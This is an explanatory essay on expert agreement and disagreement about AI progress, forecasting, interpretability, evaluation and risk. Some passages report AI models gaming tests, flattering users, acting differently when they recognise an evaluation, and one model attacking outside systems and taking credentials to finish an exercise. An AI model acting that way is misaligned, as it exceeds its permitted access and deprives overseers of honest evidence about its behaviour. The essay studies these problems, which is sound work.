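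Suppose the safety researchers also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and answers to both questions were about equally spread out. The difference between the two groups alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even if the two answers were uncorrelated among the other respondents. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how much of it remains.

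It is also unclear whether reading about AI makes people worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their views before and after. Their views barely changed. However, reading a short excerpt is a poor substitute for knowing a literature, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text. The experiment is too small to show that information makes no difference, but it doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity explains the lack of concern.

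In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks stem "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. Sceptics can therefore attribute others' worries to ignorance of AI, while worried specialists can attribute the sceptics' views to ignorance of AI safety. Both explanations may be partly right, but neither shows that better-informed opponents would change their minds.

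### Why "unsolved" does not mean "dangerous"

An unsolved problem is dangerous only if somebody builds systems capable of great harm before solving it, the systems fail in a harmful way, and nobody can stop them in time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a detailed version of this reasoning in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

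| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 it is feasible to build highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in highly damaging ways | 65% |
| They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% |
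| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Only the third premise is about how hard alignment is. Someone certain of that premise who kept Carlsmith's other numbers would arrive at 13%. Two researchers could therefore agree that alignment is very hard and still differ greatly on how likely catastrophe is, because they disagree about the other premises.

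Researchers disagree about future AI systems. In Field's survey, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn them off. In the same survey, 51% expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that some leading systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits, most of them connected with risk. The median respondent considered only one trait, taking actions to attain power, less likely than not.

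Developers rely on the same distinction when they admit that their models are misaligned and release them anyway. In a 2025 risk report, Anthropic argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. It treated lesser forms of misalignment separately, such as flattering users or writing code that passes a test without doing the job. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents, the International AI Safety Report likewise concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control.

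Those incidents are only weak evidence for the premise about seeking power. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. But the incidents make it less reassuring to think of AI as a tool without goals of its own. Mythos 5 attacked outside systems just to complete an exercise, and it acquired accounts and credentials because they were useful for that, which is a mild form of instrumental convergence. An off switch is also useful only if somebody notices a problem, and Anthropic did not discover one of the four incidents, from January 2026, until August.

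## Do researchers agree that AI is advancing quickly, and where does the agreement stop?

Most AI researchers and forecasters agree that AI is advancing quickly and will change society a great deal. They disagree about how much of the progress on tests carries over to ordinary work, what will slow AI's progress, and whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. On most questions about AI progress resolved so far, the typical expert predicted less progress than occurred.

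### Rising expectations

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI will be by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's scale for comparing technologies. The scale puts credit cards at Level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at Level 8 (the century), agriculture at Level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at Level 10. On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching Level 8, 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

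Both groups raised their expectations slightly. Among the 264 panelists who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, while 11% lowered theirs by that much. The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical, moved about twice as far as the experts, so the two groups now agree more closely.

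The institute also asked whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's valuable non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance and, if it happens, expected it in 2050.

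Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, because they would also see a 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. They would reach 50% in the late 2050s, so the answers don't show that experts expect AGI by 2050. Still, forecasters gave much longer timelines a few years ago. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, while the LEAP superforecasters' answers imply about 40% by 2047. Part of the difference comes from LEAP's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work.

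### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. It then runs the model on each task, normally six times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

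P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^k)

where T is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and k is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If k is 1, for example, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be well above or below even. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human times are for people new to the project, such as freelance contractors, so someone who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

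*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months, with signs of a faster trend since 2024.

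These figures depend on which tasks METR chooses. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The newest tasks are also so long that METR has mostly estimated how long people would take instead of timing them. "About a working week" is therefore a rough figure.

### What the experts' forecast implies

LEAP panelists also forecast METR's measurements. When the wave opened in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert gave an even chance that it would reach 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. We can work out how fast they expected AI to improve, because a horizon that starts at h and doubles every d months will be

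h × 2^(t/d)

after t months. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes about 2.4 doublings, since 1.5 × 2^2.4 is roughly 8. There were about 44 months between the survey and the start of 2030, so the median expert's date implies one doubling every 18 months. If the expert meant the end of 2030, it is one every 23 months.

| Assumed doubling time | When the horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's latest trend) | January 2027 |
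| 7 months (METR's original trend since 2019) | September 2027 |
| 8 months (median superforecaster) | Start of 2028 |
| 18 months (median expert) | Start of 2030 |

The comparison is reasonable because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success. The median expert therefore forecast a slowdown to about a fifth of METR's latest rate.

The experts apparently expected the slowdown to begin after 2026. Their median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of that year requires a doubling about every 7 months, but getting from there to 8 hours by the start of 2030 requires only one every 29 months. They may have expected a technical obstacle or a shortage of computing power. They may also have chosen 2030 as a round number without checking what growth rate it implied.

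On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result accounted for more than one of the 2.4 doublings and nearly all the progress the experts had expected by the end of the year.

### Whether progress on tests carries over to work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Much real work has neither. In its November update, METR added tasks that require more judgement, such as designing a new evaluation for its researchers to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-written designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models have still improved at designing evaluations.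 METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

Organisations that try AI on their own work report similar limits. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its own index of AI capabilities. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, summarises OpenAI's published figures on how its researchers use coding agents. The agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. If success rates near 50% are typical for tasks of two to four hours, the horizon for research at OpenAI is perhaps a twentieth to a tenth of the working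 week that METR measured.

The gap is wider at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from Epoch's index. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google, by Faisal's account. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's trend are badly misleading.

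This gap might only mean a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if the ratio stayed constant, ordinary work would be 18 months behind the tests at METR's latest rate. Naam argues that the ratio is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than it would have on the METR trend. If the ratio keeps growing, the tests will become steadily less useful as a guide to ordinary work, but four months of data from one company is weak evidence that it will.

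The 80% figures also depend on how many tasks are impossible, which is one of the objections Naam discusses. If 15% of employees' requests were impossible because of a missing file or a mistaken assumption, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. METR knows that people can complete most of its original tasks because it timed people doing them, but nobody checks employees' requests this way. Bad requests may therefore explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it, because models also did badly on METR's judgement tasks and on Epoch's work.

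This dispute also divides the teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, both teams accepted that there is an important gap between test scores and usefulness. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, think existing tests have poor construct validity, meaning they fail to measure the ability they are supposed to measure. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thinks the gap is smaller and treats some of the tests METR uses as important evidence of how soon AI could automate AI research.

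### What could slow progress down

In a survey for a 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about a method and not a date, so the result doesn't show that most researchers expect progress to stall. A respondent could expect AGI within ten years and still think that it will require a new idea.

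It is also hard to tell whether the 76% have been right so far. Companies have built larger versions of the same models, but much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check the answer, and much less well for tasks like choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for years whether the choice was good. Whether the recent progress is evidence against the 76% depends partly on whether reinforcement learning counts as a current approach or a new one.

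Narayanan and Kapoor expect the speed of adoption to limit how quickly AI affects the economy, even if the technology keeps improving. Businesses have to learn where AI is reliable and then reorganise their work around it, as they once did with electricity. Economists seem to expect something similar. Those in a 2026 study by the Forecasting Research Institute expected substantial advances in AI but economic growth fairly close to its historical trend. They can agree with AI researchers that the technology is advancing quickly and still expect much smaller effects.

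The *AI 2027* team accepts much of this for today's AI. The joint statement predicts gradual adoption until there is "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The two sides disagree about how such systems would come about. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers would need a long process of real-world feedback, while the *AI 2027* team thinks AI could reach that level quickly by automating AI research.

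### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

New evidence on that question arrived in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR extensive access. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

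Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers' own work must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra attributes progress to more computing power for training and better methods for using it. If the two had contributed equally and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a factor between two and three.

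Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

research output = √(labour × computing power)

With no extra computing power, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for this, Cotra suggests that AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour by about ten, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of 12. If better models keep speeding up work on the next ones, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

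That extrapolation warrants caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also reported the doubling on an internal version of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, so any doubt about whether test scores reflect real work applies to this figure too.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a more direct measurement from a small experiment. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain between model generations, but the task was well defined and easy to score. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's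 researchers are also writing code faster and running more experiments, though the company expects overall progress to speed up by less because research has many other bottlenecks.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's assessment strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating by itself. A doubling in the pace of progress without much extra computing power rules out the view that a shortage of computing power would prevent any speed-up. The shortage could still become serious later, which Davidson always considered more plausible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bottlenecks outside the laboratory too, but they have conceded that they are more likely to be wrong about AI as a whole if recursive self-improvement happens. This makes it one of the few questions where an observable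 result could change a sceptic's mind.

### How the shared forecasts have turned out

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the 2022 tournament's forecasts. Both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated progress on three tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The superforecasters had also given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The review found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy on such questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so the errors do not show which camp is right about catastrophe.

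LEAP's panelists soon made a similar mistake. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader objected that the jump looked larger than it was because the test had only 15 problems, but the forecast was still about five years too slow.

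The biggest surprise came in mathematics. LEAP experts had given a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026. The early date suggests that the experts expected slower progress, though the proof alone doesn't make their forecast wrong. If they had spread their 60% evenly over the years to 2040, they would have given about 5% by that date, and they would have given even less if, as is probable, they expected AI to improve over time.

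The joint statement's forecast was no better. Its signatories disagree about almost everything further ahead, but all of them expected that in early 2029 AI would still not be able to "independently discover new science". On 6 October 2026, less than a year after the statement, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. According to djbinder, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, have solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

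AI has clearly discovered new mathematics with little human help, which most readers of the statement would not have expected before 2029. The signatories could reply that mathematics is not science in the sense they meant, or that people chose the problems. METR's finding that models are still poor at designing evaluations supports a narrower version of their forecast. The signatories also predicted that AI would speed up research before strong AGI, "but not dramatically so". Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling of progress due to AI as dramatic acceleration, and Cotra concludes from METR's assessment that the company has already reached that threshold.

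Other parts of the statement have held up better. The signatories expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks within a few years but still fail at some mundane tasks. Both the test results and Epoch's experience with real work are consistent with that.

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon, by contrast, already look too low. By May, the horizon had nearly reached the level the experts forecast for the end of 2026, and the exponential trend still held in November, as Faisal reports.

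This record probably makes experts look somewhat worse than they are. A forecast for 2030 can be shown to be too slow as early as 2026, but it can't be shown to be too fast until 2030, so early scoring catches more forecasts that were too slow. The tournament's forecasts for 2025 don't have this problem, but they were also too low.

People who correct for past underestimates can also go too far. At the start of 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within about two months this looked too low, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. In November, METR reported a time horizon of a working week, well below the new guess.

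Experts can evidently agree about AI progress and still be wrong. So far they have mostly underestimated it, especially on problems whose answers a computer or a mathematician can check. On messier work, people have sometimes expected too much. Those who applied METR's trend directly to the workplace, for example, expected far more than OpenAI and Google have seen.

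## Do researchers agree that AI is deployed faster than it is understood and tested?

Few researchers dispute that companies release AI models before anyone fully understands them, or that tests before release are a poor guide to how models behave afterwards. But some researchers want better evidence before governments impose costly precautions, while others want to act now because the evidence may come too late.

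### Two gaps in knowledge

Engineers write the program that trains a language model, but training produces the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. So when a model does something strange, its developers can't look up the instruction responsible. They can test the model, but the public uses it in far more situations than any test includes.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers both problems. It describes models' behaviour as "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. It also warns of an "evaluation gap": "benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk". (A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models.)

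Bengio and colleagues, the independent experts who wrote the report, had full discretion over its content. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations each nominated a member of its advisory panel. Nominating a member does not commit a government to the findings, and the experts make no specific policy recommendations, which probably made agreement easier. Still, the contributors included prominent sceptics as well as people who fear extinction. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published by the OECD, likewise describes an emerging consensus among leading experts and among countries that regulate AI in very different ways.

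In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 20% of researchers thought it more likely than not that users of typical advanced AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices.

### Whether models are becoming easier to understand

Some researchers now think models are less mysterious inside than most of the field had assumed. A neural network contains many small units called neurons, each of which responds to certain inputs. One neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons mix unrelated concepts like this, researchers learn little about what a model is doing from seeing one neuron become active.

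Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that such mixtures are rare. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret fewer than 2% of the neurons it examined. The 90% estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job.

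Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but it could still do unrelated things on different occasions. For example, one neuron helped produce the word "John" both for the Gospel writer and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

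Understanding single neurons is far from enough to predict a model's behaviour, because so many of them act together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token (a word or part of one) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed about 286,000, roughly 20 times as many as the smallest. Even if each of those neurons had a single clear function, researchers would still have to work out what they do together.

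*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, showed that one model could use a short description of a neuron in another model to distinguish passages the neuron responds to from random text with 95% accuracy. But a developer needs to know whether the model being described will deceive a customer, and nobody has shown that a collection of such descriptions can be used to predict that.

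Partial understanding is already useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours in altered models, though they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding models, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

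### What benchmarks measure

If developers can't predict a model's behaviour from its internals, they have to rely on tests, which may not measure what they are meant to measure (the problem of construct validity). For example, AI companies often use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition, as a benchmark. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on the AIME and still make mistakes with awkward numbers, in which case its score would overstate its general mathematical ability.

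One way to check is to compare tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several mathematics benchmarks measure the same ability, models' scores on them should rise and fall together. The scores should also differ enough from scores on other kinds of test to show that the benchmarks aren't all measuring a more general quality.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), an Oxford-led study by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks tried to measure something with a vague or contested definition, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Only 16% used statistical methods to compare models.

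The lack of statistics matters most for small tests. The AIME has 15 problems. A model that can solve 80% of such problems will get 12 right on average, but its score will vary by luck, falling between 10 and 14 about nine times in ten. Two equally good models could easily score two or three problems apart, and a company could advertise the difference as progress.

Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations, most of which are ordinary good practice in other sciences. They want designers to define what they are measuring, choose tasks that represent it, check whether models have already seen the questions, and examine the errors models make. The review covers published academic benchmarks, so it offers little evidence about the private tests that companies run before a release. In those tests, there is also a risk that the model may recognise that it is being tested.

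### Models that recognise tests

Safety tests often put a model in a staged situation, such as one where it could cheat without getting caught, and record what it does. A good result is reassuring only if the model would do the same in real use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

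Several measurements suggest that models are recognizing more often that they are being tested. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed awareness of testing in 1% to 2% of cases, and later experimental models in 20.6%. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. These figures come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend.

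Models' comments about being tested can also be misleading. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations more often than its predecessor (80% of the time, up from 72%) but mentioned this less often (in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%). A developer who counted only the mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

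Recognising a test also seems to change how models behave. Hobbhahn, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when they increased it.

A rough calculation shows how much this can weaken a good result. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned. Suppose also that an aligned model passes every test, while a misaligned one passes whenever it recognises the test, and one time in ten when it does not.

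| Share of tests a misaligned model recognises | Chance of misalignment after one pass | Chance after 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | Almost zero |
| 80% | 8.4% | 0.2% |
| 96% | 9.7% | 5.1% |

If the model recognises 80% of tests, a developer can compensate by running more of them, but at 96%, even 20 passes only halve the original 10%. The calculation also assumes that recognising one test makes the model no more likely to recognise the next. Real tests often share the same artificial features, so 20 passes may lower that figure by less than half.

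However, a model that classifies a situation as a possible test does not necessarily behave differently as a result. If it classifies real use the same way, its behaviour in tests could still be a good guide to its behaviour in use. Developers need to know how well a model can distinguish tests from real use, and they can't measure that by counting only how often it classifies tests as tests. Experts also disagree about how much staged tests reveal, according to AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with people from AI companies, government, charities and universities.

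### What outside reviewers could confirm

Companies combine test results with other evidence to argue that a model is safe enough to use. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it had missed. It based this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way it had trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. From each one alone, it concluded only that undetected misalignment was "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. That is reasonable if the four are largely independent, but a model good at recognising tests could undermine more than one of them. Anthropic listed among the report's limitations that it may have underestimated this ability.

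Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of their alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. If they are right, the main reason to think the risk is low will weaken as models improve.

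The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR had much more access for its second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published that in November, and an early warning is much less useful if nobody can tell for months whether a model has triggered it.

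METR (2026) had raised some of the same concerns in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6. It judged the risk "very low but not negligible", and worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, so its judgment relied partly on evidence from after the release.

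### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may have no protection when the harm comes if they wait. One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* points out that the evidence often arrives only after a technology is in wide use.

Sceptics tend to see this as a reason for patience. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures taken under uncertainty can backfire, for example by concentrating AI in a few companies. They think governments should make reducing the uncertainty a goal in itself. Some of the evidence can come only from real use. Skorburg (2026) describes in *Will AI Harm Us?* how the driverless taxi company Waymo began with safety drivers in a few sunny suburbs, where it collected data that no simulator could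 provide. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Skorburg thinks AI companies have been less careful, since they release agents whose reliability lags far behind their abilities. But he thinks this unreliability makes an AI takeover unlikely for now.

Pessimists reply that Waymo, like the makers of jet engines, could learn from its failures because each one was small. A developer also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. This is a good reason to be wary when an AI company makes such demands, but it doesn't show that an independent sceptic is wrong to make them.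 A more basic obstacle, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. More time won't produce the evidence unless somebody develops those methods.

Whether to wait depends on how soon the harm could come and how much we would learn in the meantime. Suppose a $10 billion precaution would prevent a $1 trillion disaster, there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, and a year of research would show whether it is. Waiting has a 90% chance of avoiding a needless $10 billion expense, so it saves $9 billion on average. Waiting is the better choice if the danger, assuming it is real, has less than about a 9% chance of causing the disaster within that year.

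Sceptics expect dangers to develop gradually and visibly, so they would consider that chance low. Pessimists often consider it higher, and doubt that a year of research would settle anything. They also have a much larger loss in mind. If the loss is the $8,000 trillion used earlier for human extinction, the limit falls from 9% to about 1 in 90,000, and waiting is almost never worthwhile. A sceptic can fairly repeat the earlier objection that such large losses would justify almost any precaution.

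Both sides have to rely on poor tests. A law that forbids releasing a model until it passes the tests gives little protection if the model can recognise them, and a government that waits for tests to reveal a danger may act too late. Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. METR thought the risk from Anthropic's models was low, but also that the company's report could not confidently rule out misalignment. Anthropic would have failed if it had to prove that its models were aligned, as would regulators if they had to prove that the models were dangerous.

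## Why is agreement wider on misuse and present harms than on misalignment?

Disputes over the burden of proof are hardest to settle when nobody has yet seen the danger on a large scale. Researchers agree more readily about harms that people already cause with AI, such as deepfakes and fraud, because they can see examples, understand the motives, and take the harms seriously without expecting superhuman AI. They mostly agree that these harms deserve concern, but they still disagree about how much AI adds to what criminals and propagandists could do without it.

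### What researchers worry about

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The table shows the share who answered "substantial" or "extreme" for eight of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
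| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |
| Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% |
| A powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | Between a third and 71% |
| AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful and reduce people's role in decisions | Between a third and 71% |

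The last two scenarios are about misalignment, and the paper gives no exact share for either. Neither share can be above 71%, because the first five rows are the five highest. AI Impacts reports that for each scenario, at least a third of respondents had substantial or extreme concern. Ranked by "extreme" concern alone, the two misalignment scenarios came seventh and tenth out of 11.

Researchers take some extreme harms more seriously than some everyday ones. Almost three-quarters were seriously concerned about dangerous groups making things like engineered viruses, which could kill millions of people. Fewer than half were as concerned about automation, which many people would consider a more ordinary worry. The answers are also hard to compare because, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, a scenario may cause concern by being likely, disastrous or both. False information was already spreading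 in 2023, while the first misalignment scenario included a catastrophe in its description.

In the 2024 UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar order of concerns when they asked researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. Malicious use came up in 10.6% of the answers, misuse in 9.9%, misinformation in 8.8% and jobs in 7.1%. Alignment and control came up in 4.0%, and existential risk in 3.4%.

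This ranking depends partly on how the team drew its categories. Alignment and existential risk together make up at most 7.4% of answers, which would put them level with worries about jobs. Adding the team's separate categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment would bring the total to as much as 12%. But worries about use can be combined too, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Worries about use therefore remain well ahead on any reasonable grouping.

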